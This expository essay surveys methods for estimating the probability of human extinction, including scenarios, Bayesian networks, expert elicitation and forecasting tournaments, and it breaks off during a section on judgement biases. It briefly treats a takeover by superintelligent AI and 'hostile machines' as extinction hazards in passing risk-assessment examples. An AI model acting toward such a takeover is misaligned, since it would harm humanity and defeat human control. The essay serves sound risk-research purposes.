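# Combining scenarios, Bayesian networks and expert elicitation to estimate the risk of human extinction

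## Why the probability of human extinction is hard to estimate

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers have studied its possible causes for several decades and want to know how probable it is, if only to decide which dangers deserve the most work. Because it has never happened, they cannot estimate its probability by counting earlier cases. They rely instead on scenarios of how it might happen, models that calculate the risk from its parts, and the judgement of people who know the hazards. Since 2013, several researchers have proposed using these methods together.

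In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the causes that scholars take seriously. For natural threats, the data are fairly good and the likelihood of extinction is extremely low. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Human-made threats are far more uncertain, and specialists often disagree about them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the century. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, every cause is hard to assess for at least one of three reasons: the event is extremely rare, it has no precedent, or it would require several dangers to interact.

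### Severity and time horizon

Extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain alive by a stated date. An estimate has no definite meaning unless it gives the date and clearly defines the outcome. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from outcomes that resemble extinction but are more likely.

A global catastrophe is the mildest of these outcomes. Scholars have not agreed on a threshold for it. One well-known proposal is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that funds work on such risks, requires the death of 10% of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Collapse means the breakdown of the institutions and supplies on which large societies depend. People survive it, and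 their descendants may rebuild. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes a collapse with no recovery and some kinds of lasting tyranny.

The risk from nuclear war depends heavily on whether one is estimating global catastrophe or extinction. One team of climate modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun, though another team expects much less smoke. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. To use invented numbers, if such a war had a 10% chance of happening this century, and a 1% chance of leaving no survivors if it happened, it would add 10 percentage points to the risk of global catastrophe and 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

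Experienced authors also conflate these outcomes. Ord's best-known estimate, one in six for the coming century, is for existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls it similar to the 19% that risk experts gave for extinction before 2100 in a 2008 survey, but extinction is a narrower outcome, so the two estimates support each other less than they seem to.

### Probability, and how evidence changes it

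Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, examined 67 published claims about existential risks and found two notions of probability in use. A probability can be a frequency, which is the share of many repeated trials in which an event occurs, or a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Extinction allows no repeated trials, so its probability has to be a degree of belief, although some of the inputs, such as the rate of asteroid impacts, may be frequencies. This does not make the probability arbitrary, because whoever states it can be asked for reasons and has to revise it when evidence comes in.

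Revision needs the idea of a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The "1 chance in 100" in the nuclear example was one: the probability of extinction given war. Mathematicians write it P(extinction | war), and multiplying it by P(war) gives the probability that both happen. Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

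P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E) is the probability of seeing the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Suppose that the chance of one such eruption in a given period of the past was 1/2, and that humanity had a 1/10 chance of surviving it and was certain to survive otherwise. The probability that the eruption happened and humanity survived is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that there was no eruption and humanity survived is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the total probability of survival is 0.55. Given that humanity did survive, the probability that the eruption happened is 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 50% before survival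 is taken into account.

### From a yearly risk to a risk per century

Many estimates come as a risk per year, and readers tend to underrate what a small yearly risk amounts to. If the risk is p in each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p)^100, and the risk over the century is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Adding the yearly risks would give 20%, which is too high because it counts centuries with two disasters twice.

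The 0.2% comes from a disputed source, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which gives it as the lower limit for the yearly risk of a global catastrophe, so the 18% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The figure is based on a version of the doomsday argument, according to which a very long future is improbable if a person alive today is a random draw from all humans who will ever live. Beard and colleagues report that such arguments have produced wildly different answers, and rate them "Very Low" for rigour.

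The formula also assumes that p stays the same every year. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a study of civilisations under nuclear threat that uses Earth's documented close calls as its example, estimates a yearly hazard of very roughly 0.1% to 1% when weapons are on high alert. If those rates stayed constant, the risk over a century would be 10% to 63%, though this is the risk to a civilisation, not to the species. But the study also finds that the hazard seems to have fallen substantially after the Cold War, and that too few years have passed since then to tell by how much. When the yearly risk varies, one has to multiply the separate yearly chances of survival, which requires a judgement about how the risk will change.

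### What the past can and cannot tell

Humans have never gone extinct, so their extinction rate cannot be measured from past cases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses humanity's survival so far to limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the yearly rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that rate doubtful. If survival is counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the rate that gives a one in ten chance falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

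This is probably the most reliable number in the field, and it covers even natural causes that nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for nuclear or biological warfare or for man-made climate change. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, and the same one-in-ten test applied to that period casts doubt only on rates above roughly 3% a year, which would make disaster nearly certain within a century.

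Other changes in conditions can also make past records a poor guide to current risk. The virologist Ron Fouchier has pointed out that old laboratory accidents overstate today's danger if safety standards have risen since. David Manheim, who has studied estimates of pandemic risk, argues that air travel, crowded megacities and factory farming may have raised the danger from disease in general above its historical level. Near misses can add a little information to a short record. If the true probability of an asteroid strike is 0.004 a year, there is about a two in three chance that a hundred years of data will contain no strikes, but asteroids that passed close by still help in estimating the rate.

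Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiply their probabilities, but the results depend heavily on who does it. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a pandemic requires a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a survey, earlier risk assessments and simple models side by side, and asked readers to treat the results as initial guesses.

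Estimating the risk can also change it. A high estimate may lead people to work harder at prevention, which would lower the risk below the estimate. Beard and colleagues therefore assume that prevention efforts will continue at about their present level, though they suspect this overstates the future risk. A high estimate might instead discourage prevention. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, because they want to consume while they still can, so acknowledging the risk weakens their incentive to spend on preventing it. Nobody has settled which effect is larger, so researchers should at least state what they assume people will do.

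### Observation selection effects

The last difficulty with past data is that observers can only find themselves in a history that they survived. Nobody will ever find traces of a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, however common such catastrophes are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom therefore concluded in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that survival so far is poor evidence of safety. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way evidence reaches us filters out some of what we might have seen.

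Ćirković and colleagues warn that the historical record can understate the risk of events that threaten human survival, because we can only observe a past that humans survived. In their Toba example, the true chance of an eruption was 1/2, but the probability that survivors would find one in their past was only 1/11. The record therefore understates the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5, and this factor is larger for deadlier events. They argue that estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence for an event that would certainly kill everyone. They make an exception for hazards whose frequency can be checked away from Earth, such as collisions with stars.

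Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic and rejects the warning. The figure of 1/11 tells us what record to expect if we already know the rate. A scientist has the opposite problem, knowing the record and wanting the rate. Say that k eruptions occurred in n periods, each with probability p, and that humanity survives any one of them with probability q. The probability of that record, with no fatal eruption in it, is

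[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k.

The first three factors give the probability of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Survival enters only through q^k, which does not contain p, so it does not change the relative support for different values of p. The best-supported rate is still k/n, the observed frequency. A survivor's record contains unusually few eruptions for a given rate, but having survived is evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

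The disagreement is over whether our own survival counts as evidence about the extinction rate or is part of the background against which other evidence is weighed. Thomas argues that it counts, because a Martian who had watched the Earth from safety would have the same information as we do and ought to reach the same estimate. He concedes that how to reason about chance events that affect the number of observers will remain controversial. He seems to have the stronger case on the arithmetic. For natural extinction, the answer makes little difference to the estimate. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the effect of survival on the evidence, assuming that humans became capable of science by a single chance step, their limits changed by less than a factor of two. The limits failed only if that development takes a nearly fixed time of some 190,000 years or more, which they find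 implausible, and Thomas thinks the limits would hold even then.

### Scenarios, Bayesian networks and expert elicitation

The historical record is therefore consistent with a very wide range of probabilities for the dangers that worry researchers most. A scenario describes a sequence of events that could lead to a stated outcome, such as a border war that leads to a nuclear exchange, failed harvests and the death of the last survivors. Scenarios show how extinction could happen, including in ways that have no precedent, without giving its probability. Neither a calculation nor simply asking an expert for an estimate will produce these sequences of events.

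A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, in which each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. These probabilities can be used to calculate the risk of the final outcome, allowing for causes that tend to occur together, and Bayes' rule can be used to update the other probabilities when one variable becomes known. Someone still has to choose the arrows and probabilities, and the modeller's priors can affect the result considerably where evidence is sparse, as Beard and colleagues warn.

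Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. It supplies estimates where no data exist, and *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes it as a cornerstone of risk analysis for more than fifty years, in fields from nuclear safety to volcanoes. However, the estimates may be inconsistent with each other. If a group estimates the probability that someone builds a superintelligent machine, and then the probability that such a machine would cause extinction, the product of the two median answers can differ substantially from the group's median estimate of the probability that both happen. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who compared the methods before Beard did, wanted a panel of experts to see the results of every method before giving a final judgement.

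## The proposals to combine methods, and the case against

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, made this proposal because they distrusted the numbers then in circulation. Researchers and official commissions had called the risk of human extinction high, but in their view nobody had reached an estimate by a rigorous method suited to the question. They compared seven methods that might do better. Four were traditional:

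- In simple elicitation, a person thinks over the evidence and gives a direct estimate.
- In whole-evidence Bayesian assessment, the person divides the risk into threats that do not overlap, judges each one, and merges the results with Bayes' rule.
- In evidential reasoning, the person states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and a formula combines these imprecise probabilities.
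- A Bayesian network gives a calculated estimate from the probabilities of the events that lead to extinction.

The other three were new:

- In influence modelling, a researcher draws a simple causal model of extinction and scans existing knowledge for anything that affects its parts.
- In scenario-anchored elicitation, a person imagines ways in which humanity could die out before giving a direct estimate.
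- In possible-worlds modelling, a computer aggregates the risk over many different paths to extinction.

They judged these methods by nine criteria. Two are how much work the method requires from the people who supply the probabilities and how much it requires from whoever sets it up and keeps it current. Two more are whether it can model extinction itself and whether it can include scientific estimates of the events that contribute to extinction. The other five are how transparent its inputs and outputs are, how acceptable it is to academics, how credible and useful it is to policymakers, how easy it is to explain to non-experts, and how accurate it has been in other fields.

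Rowe and Beard (2018) report in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method and gave no overall ranking. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using the methods together. Influence modelling and scenarios would lay out the causes of extinction, a Bayesian network would assign probabilities to them, and a panel of experts would study the results of all the methods before giving direct estimates.

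In this design, the experts combine the results using their own judgement. The final number is therefore an expert judgement, as in simple elicitation, the least elaborate of the seven methods, and any improvement depends on what the experts learn from the results they are shown. If they still disagree, someone has to pool their estimates. Tonn and Stiefel also gave a sample estimate, but Beard and colleagues left it out of their survey because it was clearly an illustration, so it should not be cited as a finding.

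### Two later designs

Tonn and Stiefel wanted a better estimate of extinction risk, whereas Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, wanted to know which precautions are worth paying for. Their assessment covers all the major hazards in one study and includes global catastrophes short of extinction. For each hazard, they ask what the risk is, how big it is, what actions would reduce it, and by how much.

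The inputs differ by hazard. For asteroids, analysts can use physics, surveys of the sky and a record of past impacts. For a takeover by superintelligent AI, which has no precedent, Baum and Barrett use a fault tree, and they think much of its value comes from laying out the assumptions. The analysts also need the cost of each possible action, and they have to talk to the officials, business leaders and technologists who would carry it out, since an action that nobody is able to take should drop out of the analysis. They then combine all this by calculation. The expected cost-effectiveness of an action is

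(P₀ − P₁) × X / C,

where P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, P₁ the probability with it, C the cost of the action and X the severity of the catastrophe. Because X is the same for every action, it cancels out when one action is compared with another.

Ranking actions by this formula is not enough when the budget is limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has 10 million dollars. One action costs 6 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.36 percentage points. Two others cost 5 million each and lower it by 0.25 points each. The first action gives the most per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. Funding the other two instead lowers the probability by 0.50 points, if their effects add up. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. Baum and Barrett's assessment produces the set of actions that lowers the total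 risk the most within the budget.

Baum and Barrett want analysts to treat the hazards as one system because effects often do not add up. Food stockpiles would help survivors of a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. Other actions lower one risk and raise another. Launching a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe or, if its goals were safe, prevent several others, so the decision depends on how dangerous the world would be without it.

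The formula's weak point is X, which treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge. A programme could therefore score well by preventing disasters that humanity would have survived anyway. Someone concerned with extinction could replace P₀ and P₁ with probabilities of extinction, but would then need to know how survivors would fare after each kind of disaster, which Baum and Barrett consider the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

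Both designs rely on expert judgement about extinction, which can't be tested by waiting for the outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) tried to address this problem with a new kind of forecasting tournament, a competition in which people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them. Ordinary tournaments use questions whose answers are known within months or a few years, which makes them easy to score, but their bearing on extinction is doubtful. Questions about the year 2050 are far more relevant, but they can't be scored for decades.

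Their plan combines two ways of scoring. The first uses clusters of early-warning signs, which are short-term events that experts expect to accompany a long-term danger. Each sign should correlate strongly with the danger and weakly with the other signs, so that it adds new information. The second is Reciprocal Scoring. The organisers randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. A team can find out within days how well it predicted the other team's 25-year forecast of an engineered pandemic. The same technique works for questions that will never have an objective answer, such as which explanation is most insightful or which policy is most promising.

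The participants supply forecasts, questions and explanations, and the organisers use both scores to combine them. The result is a set of forecasts with reasons, and judgements of which policies would reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues justify using both kinds of score by arguing that their weaknesses are complementary.

An obvious flaw in Reciprocal Scoring is that two teams with the same mistaken belief will predict each other perfectly. Karger and colleagues try to write rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing and make an honest best guess the best strategy, but honest people can still share a mistake. They recommend trusting these scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict events that can be checked. They also accept that the gains may be modest and may not extend beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

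### How Beard and colleagues rated the methods

Beard and colleagues surveyed ten methods in 2020 and rated each from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it measures doubt and avoids hiding it. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results help choose policies and persuade other people. An asterisk marks ratings they were less sure about.

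| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very Low | High |
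| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Pooling that gives some experts more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method rates Low or worse on at least one criterion. Bayesian networks are among the best on rigour and uncertainty but rate Low on accessibility, because someone has to supply a probability for every conditional relationship in the diagram. Their utility is rated Medium, but this is doubtful because a network that represents the world badly can give decision-makers false confidence. At the time, nobody had applied one directly to existential risk.

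Structured elicitation means training experts, questioning them carefully or letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. It rates higher than a plain survey on every criterion except accessibility. Beard and colleagues thought existential risk researchers used it far too little. Surveys could rate higher than Low on uncertainty, but few of the researchers who run them report the uncertainty in their results or take care over who answers.

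These ratings are informal judgements, and they are not very stable. In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated a single person's opinion High for handling uncertainty, but two years later, with James Fox as a third author, they rated it Very Low. A method that weights experts by their answers to test questions scored High on both rigour and uncertainty in 2018. The 2020 survey put it in a wider class of weighting methods, which scored Low/Medium on rigour and Low on uncertainty. The criteria changed somewhat between the two papers, which explains part of the difference, but the reasons behind the ratings still deserve more attention than the ratings themselves.

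### The objection to a final panel

Although no method was clearly best, Beard and colleagues reject Tonn and Stiefel's panel, which would use several at once. They fear that it would homogenise quite different methodological perspectives, lose insight and introduce bias, and that the added work would discourage researchers from doing empirical studies at all. They would rather let researchers choose whichever method suits their circumstances.

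Rowe and Beard had also objected that a panel might use a number outside the context in which it made sense. This is a real danger, because some well-known estimates were never meant as predictions. The economist Nicholas Stern chose his figure for extinction to arrive at the highest discount rate he thought defensible (the discount rate is the rate at which an economic analysis reduces the weight of future welfare). Martin Hellman, who has studied the risks of nuclear deterrence, deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war, hoping more people would take his estimate seriously. Stern also seems to have drawn on the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. A panel that received both Stern's figure and Rees's would partly be counting one opinion twice, and the two figures concern different outcomes.

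This is a stronger objection to giving a panel whatever estimates the literature contains than to Tonn and Stiefel's design, in which the panel would presumably receive results produced for its use. Rowe and Beard themselves ask authors to state what each estimate is for, and a panel that knew this could take it into account.

The worry about homogenisation is weaker. Insight disappears only if the panel's estimate replaces the separate results, and the organisers could publish both. There is also some evidence that experts do not converge so easily. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarises a later tournament of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. However, they were responding to each other's arguments, while a panel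 would be responding to the results of different methods. The finding also undermines the case for a panel, because experts who keep their views after long argument may also keep them after reading the output of a Bayesian network. The other methods would then have contributed little to the final number.

The same tournament gives some support to the worry about bias. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This may be reasonable, since anyone who doubts that governments can cope with emergencies should worry more about all three. But it may also reflect general pessimism or optimism, which a final direct estimate would allow to override the more careful calculations. Organisers could test for this by collecting the experts' estimates before and after they see the results. Panel discussion can also cause problems.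 Beard and colleagues point out that averaging many opinions works best when they are independent, and that groups sometimes move towards the most extreme view under discussion.

Beard and colleagues are plainly right that combining methods takes a lot of resources for a small research group. Running seven methods and then convening a panel is more work than running one, and the most rigorous methods are already the hardest to apply. But a government or large foundation deciding how to divide its budget could commission the whole exercise once and use the results for years.

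Beard and colleagues say that setting priorities and comparing risks require quantification, and they call it imperative to bring different scenarios together in an integrated assessment. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to let each researcher choose a method. In their survey, every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, while several estimates for asteroids came from astronomical models. A funder comparing the AI and asteroid estimates cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the hazards and how much from the methods. A panel is one way to correct for this. Another is to apply the same method to every hazard, which is harder when one hazard has a long record and another has none.

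The panel could be useful to the funder even if its members never agreed on a probability. Rowe and Beard note that setting priorities may require only the order of the risks, and that people can sometimes coordinate their work if they agree on an upper or lower bound, even an extreme one. The objection to merging is much stronger for someone studying a single hazard in order to understand it, since they have nothing to compare and want the detail of each method.

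### Baum's reply and the answer to it

Later in 2020, Seth Baum responded to the survey in a paper, which he summarised for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he founded with Barrett. He first asked how bad an event has to be to count. Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. Either way, an analyst has to multiply the probability of the event by the probability that it does that much harm if it happens, as in the earlier example of nuclear war.

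Even a careful estimate may supply only one factor in the risk of extinction. Baum and Barrett cite a detailed study of asteroids that counted any impact of at least 200 megatons as cataclysmic. It found that asteroids as small as 300 metres across could cause such an impact, whereas earlier studies had put the minimum at a kilometre. But nobody knows what an impact of that energy would do to human society. Setting this result beside a survey answer about extinction from AI would compare the probability of an impact with the probability of extinction. Anyone combining the methods must first convert the estimates to the same severity.

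Baum also found that methods that produced better results tended to be harder to use. In the table, none of the three methods with High accessibility rates above Low/Medium on anything else, and the three strongest overall all rate Low or Very Low on accessibility. One exception, which Baum's summary does not discuss, is pooling that gives some experts more weight. It is hard to carry out and still rates poorly, so extra effort does not guarantee a better estimate.

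His last point was that people do not always need the probability. If an action lowers a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. People make many important decisions without such numbers, and decision-makers often care more about the analysis behind a figure than about the figure. This is true, but it applies less often than it seems to, because almost every action costs money that could pay for another, which is why Baum and Barrett include a knapsack problem. In their examples, a stockpile that helps against several disasters is attractive even if nobody knows which disaster is most likely, but the decision to launch a superintelligent AI could depend on the estimates.

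Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that better methods tend to be harder to use, but argued that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. They also stressed that the kind of claim that is appropriate depends on its context, and raised concerns about terms such as "existential catastrophe", which can be used with or without a value judgement. The term "extinction" avoids most of that difficulty, because whether anyone is still alive does not depend on one's view of a good future.

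Their original survey gives several examples of improvements that take little time or effort. Authors can write down their reasoning and say how uncertain they are, although many avoid doing so for fear of looking less credible. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, and one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved forecasters' accuracy. That last result comes from tournaments on world politics, where even superforecasters did markedly worse on questions more than twelve months ahead, so the training may help less with a question about the end of the century.

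## How a scenario of extinction yields a probability

Some methods need little more than time to think. One of them is scenario-anchored elicitation, from Tonn and Stiefel's comparison. Futurists often reason from imagined scenarios, though some other researchers frown on the practice. Beard and colleagues describe the method as a loop, in which the assessor does the following:

1. Imagine a scenario in which humanity goes extinct.
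2. Judge how much of the space of all possible futures this scenario represents, and how much of the smaller space of futures that end in extinction.
3. Repeat with new scenarios until they seem to cover all the extinction futures, or at least a substantial portion of them.
4. Estimate what share of all futures end in extinction. This share is the probability.

Beard and colleagues like that the method starts from extinction itself and not from the processes that might cause it, because someone who starts with a hazard can easily stop at the point where most people have died. They also report that nobody had yet applied the method well to existential risk.

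The word "space" can mislead, because each future has to be weighted by its probability. Thinking of ten stories of extinction and ten of survival does not show that the risk is 50%. In the last step, the assessor therefore still has to estimate the risk directly. The scenarios inform that estimate, but no formula determines it.

### Adding up the routes

A formula can still test whether the assessor's judgements are consistent. Let X be extinction by a stated date, and let S₁ to Sₙ be the listed scenarios. Then

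P(X) = P(X and S₁) + P(X and S₂) + … + P(X and Sₙ) + R,

where R is the residual, the probability of extinction by a route that no listed scenario covers.

The second step of the method asks for two judgements about each scenario. One is P(X and Sᵢ), the share of all futures in which humanity dies out by that route. The other is P(Sᵢ | X), the share of extinction futures that take that route. By the definition of conditional probability, dividing the first by the second gives P(X). Each scenario therefore implies an estimate of the total risk, and all these estimates should agree. Here is a consistent set of judgements, with invented numbers:

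| Route to extinction by 2100 | Share of all futures | Share of extinction futures | Implied total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.6% | 30% | 2% |
| Hostile machines | 0.4% | 20% | 2% |
| Famine under a darkened sun | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| All listed routes | 1.2% | 60% | 2% |
| Residual | 0.8% | 40% | 2% |

If the assessor had said that famine made up only 5% of extinction futures, that row would have implied a total risk of 4%, and at least one of the judgements would have had to change.

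The result depends heavily on how much of the total extinction risk the assessor thinks the list covers. With the listed routes still at 1.2%, a coverage of 90% gives a total risk of 1.3%, and a coverage of 30% gives 4%. Coverage is hard to judge because the assessor has to estimate how much of the risk comes from routes they haven't thought of. Rowe and Beard raise a similar problem for causal diagrams, where it may not be possible to identify every factor that influences an event.

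Analysts often estimate the residual less carefully than any of the named dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation included a probability for unknown future risks. Rowe and Beard found that the only source for that figure was the 2008 survey of risk experts mentioned earlier.

### Why the scenarios must not overlap

The sum is correct only if no extinction future falls under more than one scenario. Published scenarios rarely meet this condition. Several appeared in a single 2009 issue of the journal *Futures*. *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) describes a warming world with famine, floods and wars over resources, then the release of deadly engineered organisms, and finally an impact from space that brings on an ice age. In *Gaia bites back* (Jones, 2009), the planet settles at a temperature too high for human life. *World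 on fire* (Morgan, 2009) presents one scenario about nuclear war and another about runaway climate change.

Global warming appears in the work of all three. Adding up the probabilities of the scenarios would therefore count some futures more than once. Suppose 0.6% of futures end in an extinction to which warming contributed, 0.5% end in one to which nuclear war contributed, and 0.3% are in both groups because warming helped to start the war. Adding the first two figures gives 1.1%, but the correct total is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8%.

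Assessors can fix this by replacing individual stories with classes and adopting a rule that puts every extinction future into exactly one class. ÓhÉigeartaigh loosely groups the causes into threats from outside, such as asteroids, and threats that humans create, such as war. These groups leave few gaps, but Carpenter and Bishop's scenario contains both kinds of threat. Sorting by whatever kills the last survivors would put their scenario in one class, as an impact. But this rule is less helpful to someone deciding what to prevent, since the warming and the engineered organisms did much of the damage. Sorting by the first disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would be more useful for that decision. Either rule makes the sum correct if the assessor uses it throughout.

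The classes also need the same cutoff date. Carpenter and Bishop's scenario ends in about 2080, so it could count towards the risk of extinction before 2100. *A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) describes an extinction in which the last human dies by the year 3000. A scenario that takes that long adds nothing to the probability of extinction by 2100, even if its first disasters come much sooner.

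### The probability of a single story

Classes are also necessary because a single detailed story has a probability close to zero. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative has published extinction narratives set in 2075. In one of them, nearly thirty years of rapid growth in technology and finance end with a devastating blast connected with a new energy technology. The world economy contracts, nations fight over depleted resources, and the conflict escalates until humanity goes extinct.

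Imagine a story with five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3%. A sixth step at 50% brings it down to 1.6%. Every further detail, such as the year of the blast or the country where it happens, lowers the probability again unless the detail was certain anyway. Ten steps at 90% each, all of which sound close to certain, give only 35%. And 50% is generous for most of the steps on the way to extinction. Five steps at 10% each give 1 in 100,000.

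Extinction may be probable even if each story that leads to it is improbable. Ten mutually exclusive stories, each as probable as the first, would have a combined probability of 31%. Most steps also have substitutes. For example, resource wars could follow a drought or a financial crash instead of a blast. Multiplying the probabilities of twenty conditions for a disaster will usually give a tiny number, but the calculation is valid only if each condition is necessary and each probability assumes that the previous conditions have been met.

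A story's low probability is therefore very weak evidence about the probability of the class it belongs to. Estimating the probability of extinction through war requires judging the whole class, including wars that nobody has written a story about. The story can help by showing at least one way that war could cause extinction.

### How stories distort judgement

People do not naturally treat added detail as a reason to doubt a scenario. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report telling 142 students about Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, which cannot be more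 probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

Another of their experiments is closer to the study of extinction. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events together. The combination is a special case of the suspension, yet the forecasters gave it more than three times the probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

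Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. They weigh the support for one description, s(A), against the support for its alternative, s(B), and their stated probability is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what a description includes tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

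Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged natural causes as a single category put them at 58%. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single figure was 32%, and the separate figures for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. About 92% of American deaths were natural, so judging the causes separately made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones.

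Because of unpacking bias, the way an organiser divides the list of extinction risks can change the total. Separate questions about natural disease, engineered disease and disease after a war will probably produce a larger sum than one question about disease. If the organiser divides disease but not war, disease will look more dangerous relative to war. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2008 survey, listed this bias among their reasons for treating its results cautiously. An organiser could measure the effect by giving the divided list to half the experts and the undivided list to the other half.

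The residual has the opposite problem, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in *Fault Trees* (1978). They gave people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. The participants estimated each branch's share of failures. Those who saw the full tree assigned about 8% to "all other problems".

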